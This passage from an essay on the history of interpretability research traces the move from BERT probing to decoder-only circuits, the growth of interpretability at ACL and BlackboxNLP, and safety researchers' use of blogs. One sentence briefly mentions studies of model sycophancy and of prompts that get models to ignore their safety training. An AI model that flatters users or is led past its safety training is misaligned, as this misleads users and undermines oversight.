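Most of the probing studies described earlier used BERT, while nearly all the circuits were found in decoder-only models. The two communities started with different models, but NLP researchers have since largely moved to decoder-only models too, so anyone relying on the older results needs to know whether they hold for the newer models.

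### What researchers knew about BERT in 2020

BERTology grew so fast that its reviewers struggled to keep up. The first version of *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), posted in February 2020, covered about 40 papers. By June there were over a hundred, and the final version covers more than 150. The survey stops there partly because it reached its page limit in August, according to an article in The Gradient, *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*.

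Researchers agreed most about syntax, which studies with different data and methods found most clearly in BERT's middle layers. Hewitt and Manning's probes, for example, worked best on layers 6 to 9 of the smaller BERT and 14 to 19 of the larger one. The lower layers held more information about word order, and the last layers were the most specialised for BERT's training task of filling in blanks.

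Researchers agreed less about simpler properties. Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech and phrases in the early layers, but Nelson Liu and colleagues got their best results for both in the middle layers. Rogers and colleagues could not resolve the disagreement because the studies used different probing tasks. Two studies of attention heads found heads that track direct objects, but their findings on subjects and adverbs conflicted.

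The largest open problem was whether BERT needed any of this knowledge. Allyson Ettinger had found that BERT's predictions did not change when she shuffled the words in its input, cut sentences short, or removed subjects and objects. Either BERT's knowledge of syntax was incomplete or it could do its tasks without that knowledge. Rogers and colleagues thought the second explanation more likely, because extra training on parsing had hardly improved BERT's performance on other tasks. They noted that far fewer papers had studied which knowledge BERT uses than which knowledge it contains, and concluded that the field still had more questions than answers.

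### Counting titles

The titles of papers at BlackboxNLP, the main workshop for this kind of research, give a rough measure of what happened next.

| Year | Papers counted | Titles naming BERT or a variant | Titles naming GPT-type or large language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 2020 | 31 | 8 | 0 |
| 2021 | 43 | 8 | 0 |
| 2022 | 37 | 2 | 2 |
| 2023 | 29 | 3 | 4 |
| 2025 | 32 | 1 | 14 |

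The first count includes variants such as RoBERTa and puns such as "BERTnesia". The second includes any title with "large language model", "LLM" or the name of a decoder-only model, such as GPT-2 or Gemma-2. One title from 2025, *From BERT to LLMs*, appears in both. The 2019, 2020 and 2025 titles come from the *Proceedings of the 2019 ACL Workshop BlackboxNLP*, the *Proceedings of the Third BlackboxNLP Workshop* and the *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop*. The rest come from dblp, a computer science bibliography, which lists them under *4th BlackboxNLP@EMNLP 2021*, *5th BlackboxNLP@EMNLP 2022* and *6th BlackboxNLP@EMNLP 2023*. Neither count includes 2024 or the last paper of 2020.

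Both columns underestimate how often researchers studied these models. Geiger and colleagues tested BERT in their 2020 paper on INFER but didn't name it in the title, and the title of the 2023 paper on Othello-GPT doesn't mention GPT. "LLM" also became a fashionable word, which may exaggerate the later rise. But fashion in wording is unlikely to explain why BERT went from about a quarter of the titles in 2020 to a single one in 2025, for a paper comparing it with newer models.

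### Why the models changed

Ferrando and colleagues give the most direct explanation, which is that the success of decoder-only models prompted researchers to analyse them. Earlier surveys of interpretability in NLP had concentrated on encoders.

Much of that success came from a change in how people used language models. With BERT, they usually trained a separate copy for each task. In 2020, OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could attempt many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. GPT-3 could also write long texts, which BERT was not designed to do. Decoder-only models became the most widely used, so their behaviour most needed explaining.

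OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, so outside researchers could not access the activations they needed to probe or patch it. They had GPT-2, and later larger models released by other groups. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, published GPT-J in 2021 and the Pythia models in 2023, and Meta released Llama the same year. These releases let outside researchers study larger decoder-only models, but they don't explain why researchers wanted to study them.

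Tools came later still. TransformerLens, a software library for reading and changing the activations of GPT-style models, appeared in 2022. In 2021 Michael Hanna had presented a workshop study of what BERT had learned about word categories. At the same workshop in 2025, he and colleagues presented circuit-tracer, a library for finding circuits of sparse features in models with up to 14 billion weights.

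The timing suggests that tools, students and funders reinforced the move but did not start it. Titles naming BERT fell from eight in 2021 to two in 2022. The 2022 workshop met on 8 December, eight days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its papers predate the surge of public interest. TransformerLens was also too new to have influenced them much. The numbers are small, and some of the fall may only reflect researchers testing several models at once and writing "pre-trained language models" in their titles. Titles about large language models rose steeply after 2023, when all these influences were present, so counting titles can't separate their effects.

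### The questions that remained

After researchers lost interest in BERT, they kept asking some of the same questions about decoder-only models. In the 2025 proceedings, for example, Stefan Arnold and Rene Gröbner used methods from mechanistic interpretability to study a traditional question about syntax, which is how a model interprets phrases that begin with *with*. In "she ate the pizza with a fork", the phrase describes the eating, but in "she ate the pizza with olives" it describes the pizza. They gave Gemma-2, a decoder-only model from Google, sentences that could continue either way, and its continuations described the action more often than the noun. To find the attention heads responsible, they converted activations into words, much as the logit lens does. By rescaling the output of a single head, they reduced the share of continuations that describe the action to 33% and raised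 the share that describe the noun to 36%.

Researchers at the workshop also continued to study factual knowledge. A 2020 paper examined how BERT acquires and forgets facts, and a 2025 paper by Ryosuke Takahashi and colleagues examined the side effects of editing facts with ROME-style methods. Takahashi and colleagues found that an edit may do more damage elsewhere when its subject is connected with many other things.

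Some questions carried over from BERT to decoder-only models, but their answers depend on the type of model. Rogers and colleagues reported that BERT represented numbers poorly, partly because its tokeniser splits similar numbers into quite different pieces. In 2025, Tanja Baeumel and colleagues found that decoder-only models have a difficulty with arithmetic that comes from writing answers left to right. The first digit of 147 + 256, for example, depends on whether the later digits produce a carry. The models they tested took only the next digit position into account. Here the tens digits add up to 9, which produces a carry only if the units digits do. Since 7 + 6 = 13, they do, and the answer is 403, but a model that uses only the tens digits to predict the carry may begin its answer with a 3.

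### Which BERT findings hold for decoders?

Several findings about attention heads in BERT also apply to decoder-only models. Both have previous-token heads. BERT's heads also attend heavily to the separator token, and decoder-only models have a counterpart to this. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that heads in these models attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is, and called this an attention sink. The first token suits this role because it is the only one that every position can attend to.

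At the 2019 workshop, Jesse Vig and Yonatan Belinkov reported that GPT-2's heads attend to grammatically related words most in the middle layers. Rogers and colleagues considered this compatible with the results for BERT.

Later studies tested more directly how linguistic levels are ordered across layers. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), Michael Li and Nishant Subramani probed models from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 for each word's dictionary form and its inflection, such as tense or number. Linear probes could read the dictionary form best in the early layers, while inflection remained easy to read throughout. The pattern was similar in encoders and decoders. These results support the idea that the lower layers stay close to the individual word, but the study didn't test the later stages of the pipeline.

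In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) used activation patching to test those later stages for sentiment. The prediction was that GPT-2's first layers would detect positive and negative words and its middle layers would adjust them to the context. Hatua built pairs of sentences such as "the movie was good" and "the movie was not good", swapped activations between them one layer at a time, and used a linear probe on the final layer to measure how much the sentiment changed.

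As predicted, the effect of a sentiment word hardly varied with its context in layers 0 to 3 of the 12 (numbered from 0). The average variability there was 0.038, compared with 0.356 in the later layers. The prediction that context would have its largest effect in the middle layers was wrong. Across 8,000 pairs covering negation, sarcasm, intensifiers and other kinds of context, no kind had its largest effect there, and eight had it in layer 11, the last.

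This is causal evidence, which most of the BERT studies lacked, but it has problems. Hatua reports that seven kinds of context had their largest effect in layers 0 to 2, but also that layers 9, 10 and 11 were the three strongest for 13 of the 15 kinds. These findings can't both be true on the same measure. Also, the probe reads the final layer, which may favour swaps made just below it.

The result contradicts Hatua's prediction more than it contradicts the research on BERT, where the agreement about middle layers concerned syntax. Tenney and colleagues found that information about meaning was spread over most of BERT, and Ganesh Jawahar and colleagues found it in the higher layers. Processing sarcasm in late layers would be consistent with either finding.

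### Why the results are hard to transfer

Suppose a researcher wants to repeat Hewitt and Manning's experiment on word depth with GPT-2. The probe has to predict how far each word is from the root of the syntax tree. Consider these two sentences:

- The horse raced past the barn.
- The horse raced past the barn fell.

In the first, *raced* is the main verb, so its depth is 0. In the second, the main verb is *fell*, and "raced past the barn" identifies which horse fell. *Raced* depends on *horse*, which depends on *fell*, so its depth is 2.

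BERT's vector at *raced* can differ between the two sentences because it can include information from *fell*. GPT-2's vector there depends only on the first three words, which are the same in both sentences, so any probe that reads it must predict the same depth for both and be wrong at least once. This is true even if GPT-2 represents the correct structure by the time it reaches *fell*. The researcher would have to look for that structure in the vectors of later words. A low score for GPT-2 on the original test could therefore mean that the information is in those later vectors, not that the model lacks it.

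The lack of later context can also hurt a model's performance. In Chinese, a number and a noun usually need a classifier between them, and the right classifier depends on the noun. "Three books" is *sān běn shū*, with *běn* as the classifier for books. *From BERT to LLMs*, by Ziqi Zhang and colleagues, found that large language models predicted classifiers less accurately than BERT, even after fine-tuning. The most useful clue is the noun that follows, which BERT can use, but a decoder-only model has to choose *běn* before it reaches *shū*.

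Training on masked words creates another difference. In BERT's top layer, the vector at each position has to identify the word that belongs there, while in GPT-2's it has to identify the next word. In 2019, Elena Voita, Rico Sennrich and Ivan Titov traced how vectors change across the layers of transformers trained in each way. With masked-word training, the lower layers take in context and partly lose the word's identity, which the upper layers then rebuild. With left-to-right training, information about the current word fades as the prediction of the next one forms. A probe for the current word's part of speech may do worse in GPT-2's last layers simply because that word matters less there.

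Even models closer to BERT can differ from it in where they hold linguistic information. Mohsen Fayyaz and colleagues (2021) found that ELECTRA, which learns to spot replaced words, held this information in deeper layers than BERT, while XLNet, which learns to predict words in varying orders, held it in earlier ones. They also warned that the layer-mixing weights Tenney and colleagues had used can mislead, because vectors in different layers differ in length. A layer number from BERT is therefore a poor guide to where a decoder-only model does the same processing. The previous-token heads are safer to compare, because researchers identified them by what they do rather than by where they are.

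### Encoders since BERT

Developers still build encoders, mainly for classification and search, which require good representations of text but don't require generating it. In December 2024, a team from Answer.AI, LightOn and other organisations released ModernBERT, which can read 8,192 tokens at once, compared with BERT's 512, and was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text and code. Interpretability researchers also still study the original BERT. *Derivational Probing* (2025) found that BERT builds small phrases in its lower layers and combines them into the structure of the whole sentence in its higher layers.

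In 2025, Orion Weller and colleagues released Ettin, a set of paired encoders and decoder-only models with between 17 million and 1 billion weights. The models in each pair have the same size and training data. BERT and GPT-2 had different training data, so when a probe gives different results on them, the cause could be the data, the direction of attention or the training task. Researchers can rule out the data by comparing the two models in an Ettin pair instead.

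## How did interpretability gain a place at NLP conferences?

Several of the NLP studies described so far first appeared at BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop that began in 2018. In 2020, ACL, the field's main conference, added a separate track for interpretability.

### The first BlackboxNLP workshop

Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała of Tilburg University founded the workshop with Tal Linzen, then at Johns Hopkins University. They held it as part of EMNLP, received 75 submissions, and saw more than 600 of the conference's attendees sign up. In their report, Alishahi and colleagues described four main kinds of work:

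- Some researchers changed a network's input and measured the effect on its performance. Anders Søgaard and colleagues removed punctuation from sentences and found that neural parsers were more sensitive to this than the previous generation of parsers.
- Others tried to decode information from a network's activations, mostly with probes.
- A third approach was to change the network so that people could understand it more easily. Felix Stahlberg and colleagues trained a translation model to indicate which source words each part of its translation came from.
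- The rest used simplified or artificial languages. Two groups trained recurrent networks to recognise correctly matched brackets. The networks coped with short strings but did poorly on strings longer than those in their training data.

Even at this first meeting, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues won the best paper award for their study of verb agreement, in which they intervened on activations.

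Other papers studied single neurons. Nina Poerner and colleagues generated word sequences to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, much as vision researchers do with images. Yova Kementchedjhieva and Adam Lopez found a unit in a character-based model that recognised the ends of words. Transformers were still new, and Alishahi and colleagues discussed only two papers that analysed one.

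The organisers worried most that nobody agreed on how to evaluate the new methods. Many researchers had only checked whether their results matched their intuitions. Some had asked people to judge explanations, but a person may find an explanation reasonable even if the model reached its decision in another way. Alishahi and colleagues thought that the field needed more rigorous quantitative tests if it was to "become accepted as part of mainstream NLP".

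### A track at ACL

Interpretability gained formal acceptance before its evaluation improved. ACL 2020 introduced four new tracks, including "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP". The programme chairs explained in ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020) that understanding the best models had become critical as the community pushed for higher performance. Yoav Goldberg, an invited speaker at the first BlackboxNLP, chaired the track. Its area chairs, who oversee reviews of individual papers, included Alishahi, Chrupała and Yonatan Belinkov. Researchers submitting a probing study could now expect people who knew the method to handle their paper.

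Authors initially sent 164 of the conference's 3,429 submissions to the new track, but the final table in ACL's *General Conference Statistics* (2020) lists only 95. About a tenth of all submissions were withdrawn or rejected without review, which would account for roughly 16 of the missing 69. The chairs must have moved most of the others to different tracks, so many authors evidently had a broader idea of interpretability than the chairs did. The track accepted 29 papers, or 30.5%, compared with 25.2% for the whole conference, excluding withdrawals and early rejections.

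By 2023 the track had more than doubled in size. Anna Rogers, who had co-written the survey of BERTology, was one of that year's programme chairs. *Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) lists 209 of the 4,864 submissions, or 4.3%, under the track. The chairs' table does not assign several hundred papers to any track, and excluding these raises the share to 5.2%. The comparable share in 2020 was 3.1%.

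Papers submitted directly to the track were about as likely as others to reach the main programme (24%). But 28% reached Findings, a separate publication for sound papers not selected for the main programme, compared with about 22% across all tracks.

EMNLP also has an interpretability track. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) counted 90 interpretability and analysis papers at the two conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023. No other track that had existed since 2020 grew as fast.

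In 2026 ACL also chose "Explainability of NLP Models" as its special theme. The proceedings of *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026) record 124 submissions to the theme, about 1% of the conference's 12,148. ACL accepted 29 of them for the main programme and 27 for Findings. The *Main Conference* call for papers describes the theme as distinct from the usual interpretability track. One of the theme's suggested questions, close to the work on steering vectors, was whether researchers could find "knobs" in a model's activations that control its behaviour, such as whether it declines to answer a question.

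### The workshop after 2018

BlackboxNLP has met at EMNLP every year except 2019, when it met at ACL. The table gives the number of papers in each year's proceedings, based on the *BlackboxNLP* page of the ACL Anthology, the association's online archive. The totals on that page are one higher, apparently because they include each volume's introductory pages.

| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
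|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 28 | 32 | 43 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 32 |

The proceedings have hardly grown, even though the subject expanded quickly at the main conferences over the same period. This is probably partly because the new tracks let authors send their best analysis papers to ACL or EMNLP itself.

The table also misses much of what people present at the workshop. In 2022, for example, the programme included 13 extended abstracts (two-page summaries that don't appear in the proceedings) and 28 papers already accepted for Findings. BlackboxNLP (2025) received 99 submissions and accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts. The other four papers in that year's proceedings came from a shared task on locating circuits and causal variables.

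### When the workshop adopted the term

The BlackboxNLP 2022 call for papers included topics such as probing, saliency methods, formal languages and techniques borrowed from neuroscience or computer vision, but did not mention mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe were both organisers that year.

The organisers, however, were already interested in the newer work. The BlackboxNLP (2022) proceedings list three keynote talks. Catherine Olsson of Anthropic spoke about induction heads, and David Bau, one of the researchers behind ROME, spoke about editing facts in language models and causal mediation analysis. The third speaker was Elena Voita, whose research on attention heads and probing belongs to the older tradition. Atticus Geiger and colleagues also presented work on causal abstraction at the meeting.

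The label appeared a year later in the call for BlackboxNLP (2023), where the fourth of ten topics was "Mechanistic interpretability, reverse engineering approaches to understanding particular properties of neural models". In 2025 the same topic came first of fifteen. The order may not mean much, since BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) lists the topic tenth of sixteen, below the decoding of information from representations. The 2026 call also invited papers that try to reproduce established results.

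The 2025 programme is better evidence that the newer work had a place at the workshop. One extended abstract proposed using head pruning, which NLP researchers had studied in 2019, to speed up path patching. Others were about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, and a full paper examined how certain prompts get models to ignore their safety training. These are common subjects in safety research, and the organisers' report on 2018 contains nothing like them.

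### Did this research influence the rest of NLP?

Conferences can accept interpretability papers without other researchers using the results. A common complaint is that interpretability research rarely offers practical ways to improve a model, and therefore has little effect on how people build new ones. Mosbach and colleagues tested this by analysing citations, surveying NLP researchers and looking closely at influential papers.

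"From Insights to Actions: The Impact of Interpretability and Analysis Research on NLP" uses a citation network of 185,384 papers. The network contains every paper published at ACL and EMNLP from 2018 to 2023, along with papers that cite them or are cited by them. The conference tracks of the ACL and EMNLP papers were known, and a classifier trained on those papers assigned the others to tracks from their titles and abstracts.

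Average citation counts can mislead, because a few famous papers receive a large share of all citations. The researchers therefore calculated how often a random paper $a$ from one track $A$ has more citations than a random paper $b$ from another track $B$ in the same year:

$$\mathrm{CSI}(A,B)=P\big(\text{citations}(a)>\text{citations}(b)\big)$$

Suppose the papers in track $A$ have 2, 3 and 100 citations, and those in track $B$ have 10, 11 and 12. Track $A$ has the higher average, 35 against 11, but its paper has more citations in only three of the nine possible pairs, so its score is 33%. Interpretability's score against machine translation in 2023 was 57.1%. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability that year.

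They also measured how often a paper connects other parts of the literature. If $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest citation paths between papers $s$ and $t$, $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through paper $v$, and $N$ is the number of pairs, then the paper's betweenness centrality is

$$\mathrm{BC}(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s\neq v\neq t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

The typical interpretability paper scored $1.23\times10^{-7}$, second only to the typical paper on large language models, which scored $1.95\times10^{-7}$. The values are tiny because each paper lies on very few of the paths in such a large network.

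Most citations of interpretability papers came from other areas of NLP, but papers in other tracks were also cited mostly from outside their own area. This finding depends on a classifier that identified interpretability papers with 78% accuracy on one test set and 88% on another.

### What the survey found

Between March and June 2024, 138 people answered the survey, and 61% of them did not work on interpretability. All but five considered interpretability research important. Among those outside the field, 60% said it gave them ideas for their own research, and 65% said it had changed how they thought about what models can and can't do.

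Most respondents thought NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without interpretability research, but that progress would still have been possible. People who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, rated its effect lower than others did. They may know its weaknesses better. Mosbach and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that people outside the field mostly read its best-known papers, whereas people inside it also read the average ones.

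Of the respondents, 72% called interpretability very important for research on bias and 63% for research on reasoning. However, 31% thought it unimportant for engineering large language models, the highest such figure among the survey's five subjects.

These numbers probably make the field look better than it is. The researchers advertised the survey through their own networks as well as on social media and mailing lists, and people who care about interpretability were more likely to answer. About 41% of respondents were PhD students, and only five were full professors. One respondent objected that the survey covered only whether interpretability was useful at all. Neither the survey nor citation counts can show whether it is a better use of limited time and money than the alternatives, which the respondent considered the harder question.

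### Was the complaint justified?

To see how the research was used, Mosbach and colleagues looked at 456 papers from outside the field that drew heavily on one of its ten most-cited papers. More than a third proposed a new method. A 2022 study by Sewon Min and colleagues of how the examples in a prompt affect a model was the basis for several new ways of choosing those examples. Other papers used datasets that test models for stereotypes to develop methods for reducing bias.

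This disproves the strongest version of the complaint, that nobody builds on interpretability research. But both examples concern how models behave, not what happens inside them. Mosbach and colleagues counted any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work internally, which is broader than even the broad technical meaning of mechanistic interpretability. Their result therefore provides little evidence about whether probes or circuits have helped anyone build a better model.

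There is some evidence that studies of a model's internals influenced people in other ways. Mosbach and colleagues examined 29 papers that more than one respondent had named as an influence on their own work. Over a third analysed representations, and about a quarter involved probing. Some papers were influential because they gave researchers a new way to picture a model, such as Mor Geva and colleagues' description of feed-forward layers as memories. (Geva is also one of the co-authors of the 2024 study.)

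The complaint is more convincing about the most prominent work in NLP. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, mainly on popular models, datasets and methods, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that such work acknowledges findings from interpretability but probably isn't driven by them.

When asked what was missing from the field, a quarter of those who answered mentioned a unified, big-picture understanding. The next most common answers were about practical use and better models. About 10% mentioned the lack of agreement on reliable methods, which had worried the founders of BlackboxNLP six years earlier. Several respondents rejected the idea that the research needed to be useful to the rest of NLP, and one wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me."

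The citation analysis also started only from papers at ACL and EMNLP. It left out BlackboxNLP, machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, and the blogs and forums where much of mechanistic interpretability first appeared. The survey partly made up for this, because respondents could name any work, and some named blog posts. Even so, the study is a much better guide to the influence of the NLP analysis tradition than to that of the safety-motivated community.

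## Why did safety-motivated researchers publish on blogs, and what followed?

The citation study by Mosbach and colleagues left out blogs and forums, where safety-motivated researchers shared most of their interpretability work until mid-2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that these researchers used LessWrong, its more specialised sister site the AI Alignment Forum, Discord and Slack chat groups, and invitation-only workshops. The results rarely appeared at academic conferences or even on arXiv, where machine learning researchers post papers before review.

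Some of the knowledge circulated only in conversation. Conjecture, an AI safety company, posted a summary of discussions between its researchers and others at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research, with a warning that it might not represent their views accurately. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that members of the community may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

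### From Distill to a company website

The Circuits essays on image models appeared in Distill, a peer-reviewed journal. Distill handled its reviews on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and made the reviews of published articles public. Its founders hoped that a journal would give interactive articles the status of ordinary scientific papers.

Distill's editors stopped accepting submissions in July 2021. Olah and three colleagues drafted the journal's closing essay (Distill, 2021), which describes volunteers who had spent 50 hours or more on a single article and burned out. Editors had to coach authors and then sometimes reject them, and publishing their own articles in the journal looked like favouritism. They also no longer believed that the journal helped authors much, because open-minded institutions took good online articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones still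 didn't.

The essay recommends that most researchers self-publish, which would let them release work quickly, use interactive diagrams and write about topics outside the scope of existing journals. Olah and colleagues also thought that authors got more useful comments by asking colleagues than by waiting for overworked reviewers. They accepted, though, that formal review could help junior researchers who had nobody to ask.

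Five months later, Anthropic opened the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website run along these lines. In the June 2022 essay about variables, published there, Olah thanks Nelson Elhage, a colleague, and Martin Wattenberg, who also worked on Othello-GPT, for their comments. Informal review like this works well for someone with Olah's contacts, but less well for a newcomer.

Researchers could also use the website to publish results too small for a paper. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team included minor points that it didn't expect to write up, and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The team repeated the request in *Circuits Updates* (2025). Conferences have little use for such material, but it can keep other researchers from repeating a failed experiment.

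### Would publishing speed up AI?

These reasons are unrelated to the risks of AI, but some researchers also worried that anyone who understood models better could build more capable ones.

Their main example was H3, a language model architecture from late 2022 that relied much less on attention than a transformer does. Its designers had used a task based on induction heads to find out what earlier alternatives to attention couldn't do. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* uses H3 to argue that most good interpretability research should not be published, while conceding that H3 itself would probably not speed up AI much. In a comment on the post, Lawrence Chan recalled that worries about H3 had led to a discussion with Marius Hobbhahn and then a joint essay.

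That essay was Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They wrote that interpretability might help people build stronger models by directly revealing an improvement, inspiring someone else's idea, or giving engineers tools for testing changes faster. They had found few cases of this, but thought that might only be because interpretability wasn't yet good enough to be useful for anything. They recommended that researchers decide case by case, first showing work that could greatly improve models to a few trusted people and publishing the rest widely. They considered it fairly safe to publish work on probing, and very safe to publish the discovery of yet another circuit.

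Readers disagreed in the comments. One argued that sharing results would help interpretability more than it helped work on making models more capable, because far fewer people worked on interpretability. Another thought current methods were harmless only because they revealed so little. This reader thought a tool that let someone rewrite the Go program AlphaGo by hand would help people both control and improve models, and that the two benefits were inseparable. A third compared interpretability to ordinary software, which improves because thousands of people use it and complain about it, and this can't happen in secret.

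Olah wrote that Anthropic considered no research area safe to publish by default. It weighed the benefits and risks of each release, and had a formal review for difficult cases.

The fear of speeding up AI is a reason to keep results private, but a poor reason to post them on a public blog. Hobbhahn and Chan saw the forums as a middle course because a larger share of their readers cared about safety, but noted that posts sometimes spread far beyond those readers and that authors can't take them back. The fear therefore probably did more to keep some results unpublished than to decide where the others appeared, though outsiders can't count the results that researchers withheld.

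### The case for academic venues

Hobbhahn and Chan also argued for publishing at conferences. Researchers who expect reviewers to read their work tend to check it more carefully, and a publication record helps them get jobs and grants. More academics might join the field if they kept seeing it at conferences they already attended.

In a 2023 social media post that Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint, Yonatan Belinkov pointed out to the newcomers that all the main NLP conferences had an interpretability track, and wrote, "Please submit your work to be reviewed in such venues". Belinkov thought that meeting at the same conferences would help the community grow even if its members disagreed about methods.

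That December, Belinkov, Hao and colleagues (2023) added a panel discussion to BlackboxNLP and invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to take part. Neel Nanda, who was on the panel, conceded that the mechanistic interpretability community's new effort to publish at conferences had not extended to specialised NLP venues, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe.

### ACL's rule on preprints

One obstacle was a rule that ACL had applied to its conferences since 2018 to keep reviewers from learning who had written a paper. Authors could not post a version under their own names, or update any version already online, from one month before the submission deadline until they received a decision.

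Suppose a conference's submission deadline was 20 January and its decisions came on 1 May. Authors could post a version with their names on it before 20 December or wait until May. If they posted early, they had to tell the conference, and ACL asked them not to publicise the paper further during review.

The rule covered any unreviewed paper that authors posted online themselves, on any site, so it would probably have covered a research post on LessWrong. Forum authors were used to posting a result as soon as they had it and revising it when readers found mistakes, and the rule prohibited both for more than four months. ACL also encouraged workshops held alongside its conferences to adopt the rule.

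In September 2023, ACL's *Survey on Anonymity Period Policy* asked members whether authors should be free to post their papers at any time and discuss them on social media. ACL adopted this change on 12 January 2024 and applied it from the 15 February deadline. Submissions still have to be anonymous, but authors can post copies with their names on them elsewhere. According to ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system that ACL's conferences share, reviewers who don't know who the authors are now get priority, and conferences will offer awards for work that authors haven't publicised.

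Saphra and Wiegreffe seem right to call the old rule a discouraging factor, but it can't have been the main one. Safety-motivated researchers had also rarely submitted to the big machine learning conferences, which let authors post preprints during review. And Saphra and Wiegreffe were still describing their absence from NLP venues months after ACL dropped the rule.

### How well did readers check the posts?

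The logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate activations as words, came from a LessWrong post in August 2020. Academics still found it, and cite it under the author's pseudonym, "nostalgebraist". Belrose and colleagues published their correction, the tuned lens, more than two years later. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite several papers from 2024 that criticise the logit lens for giving a largely incomplete causal explanation. No reviewer had asked for causal tests of the method before other researchers began to use it.

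Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper on transformer circuits contained an error that took longer to correct than to find. They had wanted to know which attention heads in a two-layer model work together. For each pair, they measured how strongly the output of a first-layer head could affect the keys that a second-layer head searches:

$$\frac{\big\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\,\big(W_{OV}^{(1)}\big)^{\!\top}\big\rVert_F}{\big\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\big\rVert_F\,\big\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\big\rVert_F}$$

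Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and the superscripts give the layer. A score of zero means nothing the first head writes can influence the second head's search. The published scores suggested that the induction heads depended on only one first-layer head, which mainly attended to the previous token.

Olah had written the software for this calculation, and it had a bug. In a forum discussion, Olah acknowledged that the bug had led the team to misunderstand the induction heads in that model. By then, Redwood's causal scrubbing tests had shown that the simple account of induction heads was incomplete for another two-layer model. Olah replied that the 2021 paper had already described heads that match longer sequences and presented the simple version only as the minimum. The paper's web page now has a correction notice and a new diagram.

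Conference reviewers rarely rerun an author's code, so they would probably have missed this bug too. But the forum let critics question the researchers in public and get detailed answers. In the same collection of comments, Olah thanks the writer of another post for an example of complicated behaviour in one-layer models that Olah hadn't realised was possible.

Causal scrubbing was published as a series of posts, and it also drew expert criticism. Olah worried that researchers were using it to explain models on very narrow kinds of text. While studying how language models do arithmetic in early work at Anthropic, Olah had found components with apparently clear roles, but many of them mainly did something else on ordinary text. These objections were serious and well informed, but they came from within the same small community. An NLP reviewer might have asked how the method compared with causal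 abstraction, a question that Jenner and colleagues took up the following year.

Posts could be hard to cite even when many people had read them. In 2022, Nanda described the network that learned modular addition in a post, which spread among academics after a popular Twitter thread. Nanda saved the post as a PDF and submitted it to arXiv, whose moderators rejected it as a "blog post". They also rejected a version that Nanda had paid someone about $200 to typeset. The work had become a proper paper by February 2023, when Nanda discussed it on the podcast AXRP (2023).

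Format also affected who got credit. ACL asks authors to cite any work that influenced them, including unreviewed work. But it expects them to know all the relevant reviewed papers, while it asks reviewers to be lenient if authors miss a preprint that is recent or little known. A researcher who published only on a forum therefore had a weaker claim to a citation from anyone who hadn't read the post.

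### Workshops at machine learning conferences

From 2023, more of this work went through formal review. That year ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted Nanda's paper on modular addition and Wang and colleagues' paper on the indirect-object circuit. Sarti and Prakash's *Mechanistic Interpretability Social* invited people to an informal meeting at ICLR 2024 about reverse-engineering transformers. Gabriele Sarti had come from NLP and co-wrote a primer on transformers with Ferrando and colleagues. The first mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML followed that July.

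The workshops kept some of the freedom of the forums. For NeurIPS 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) accepted papers of up to four or nine pages, including work still under review for the main conference. For ICML 2026 in Seoul, the workshop had a deadline of 8 May, with decisions due by 12 June. It was "non-archival", which means that a paper presented there doesn't count as formally published. Researchers could present unfinished work, get reviews and meet others in the field, and still submit the paper elsewhere later.

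### What stays on company websites

Anthropic has continued to publish on its own site. In March 2025 it released two long papers there on tracing how its models arrive at their answers. One covers the method and the other the findings, as Emmanuel Ameisen, a lead author, explains in Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*. A blog post and a short video presented the work to a wider audience. Software for tracing circuits in open models came out later that spring. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the site's feed, lists another informal update in June 2026 and a full paper in July.

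Outside researchers can use the software to test the method on models whose weights they can download. They can't repeat the experiments on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. Submitting the papers to a conference wouldn't solve this, since the reviewers wouldn't have the weights either.

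## Did safety-motivated researchers leave earlier NLP work uncited?

Conference reviewers usually tell authors which earlier papers they have missed. Few safety-motivated researchers went through such review before 2023, and that year several people publicly accused safety-motivated researchers of ignoring existing research. The accusation mixes three faults. Researchers may not know about earlier work, they may know about it and not cite it, or they may cite it but exaggerate how new their own work is.

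### The complaints

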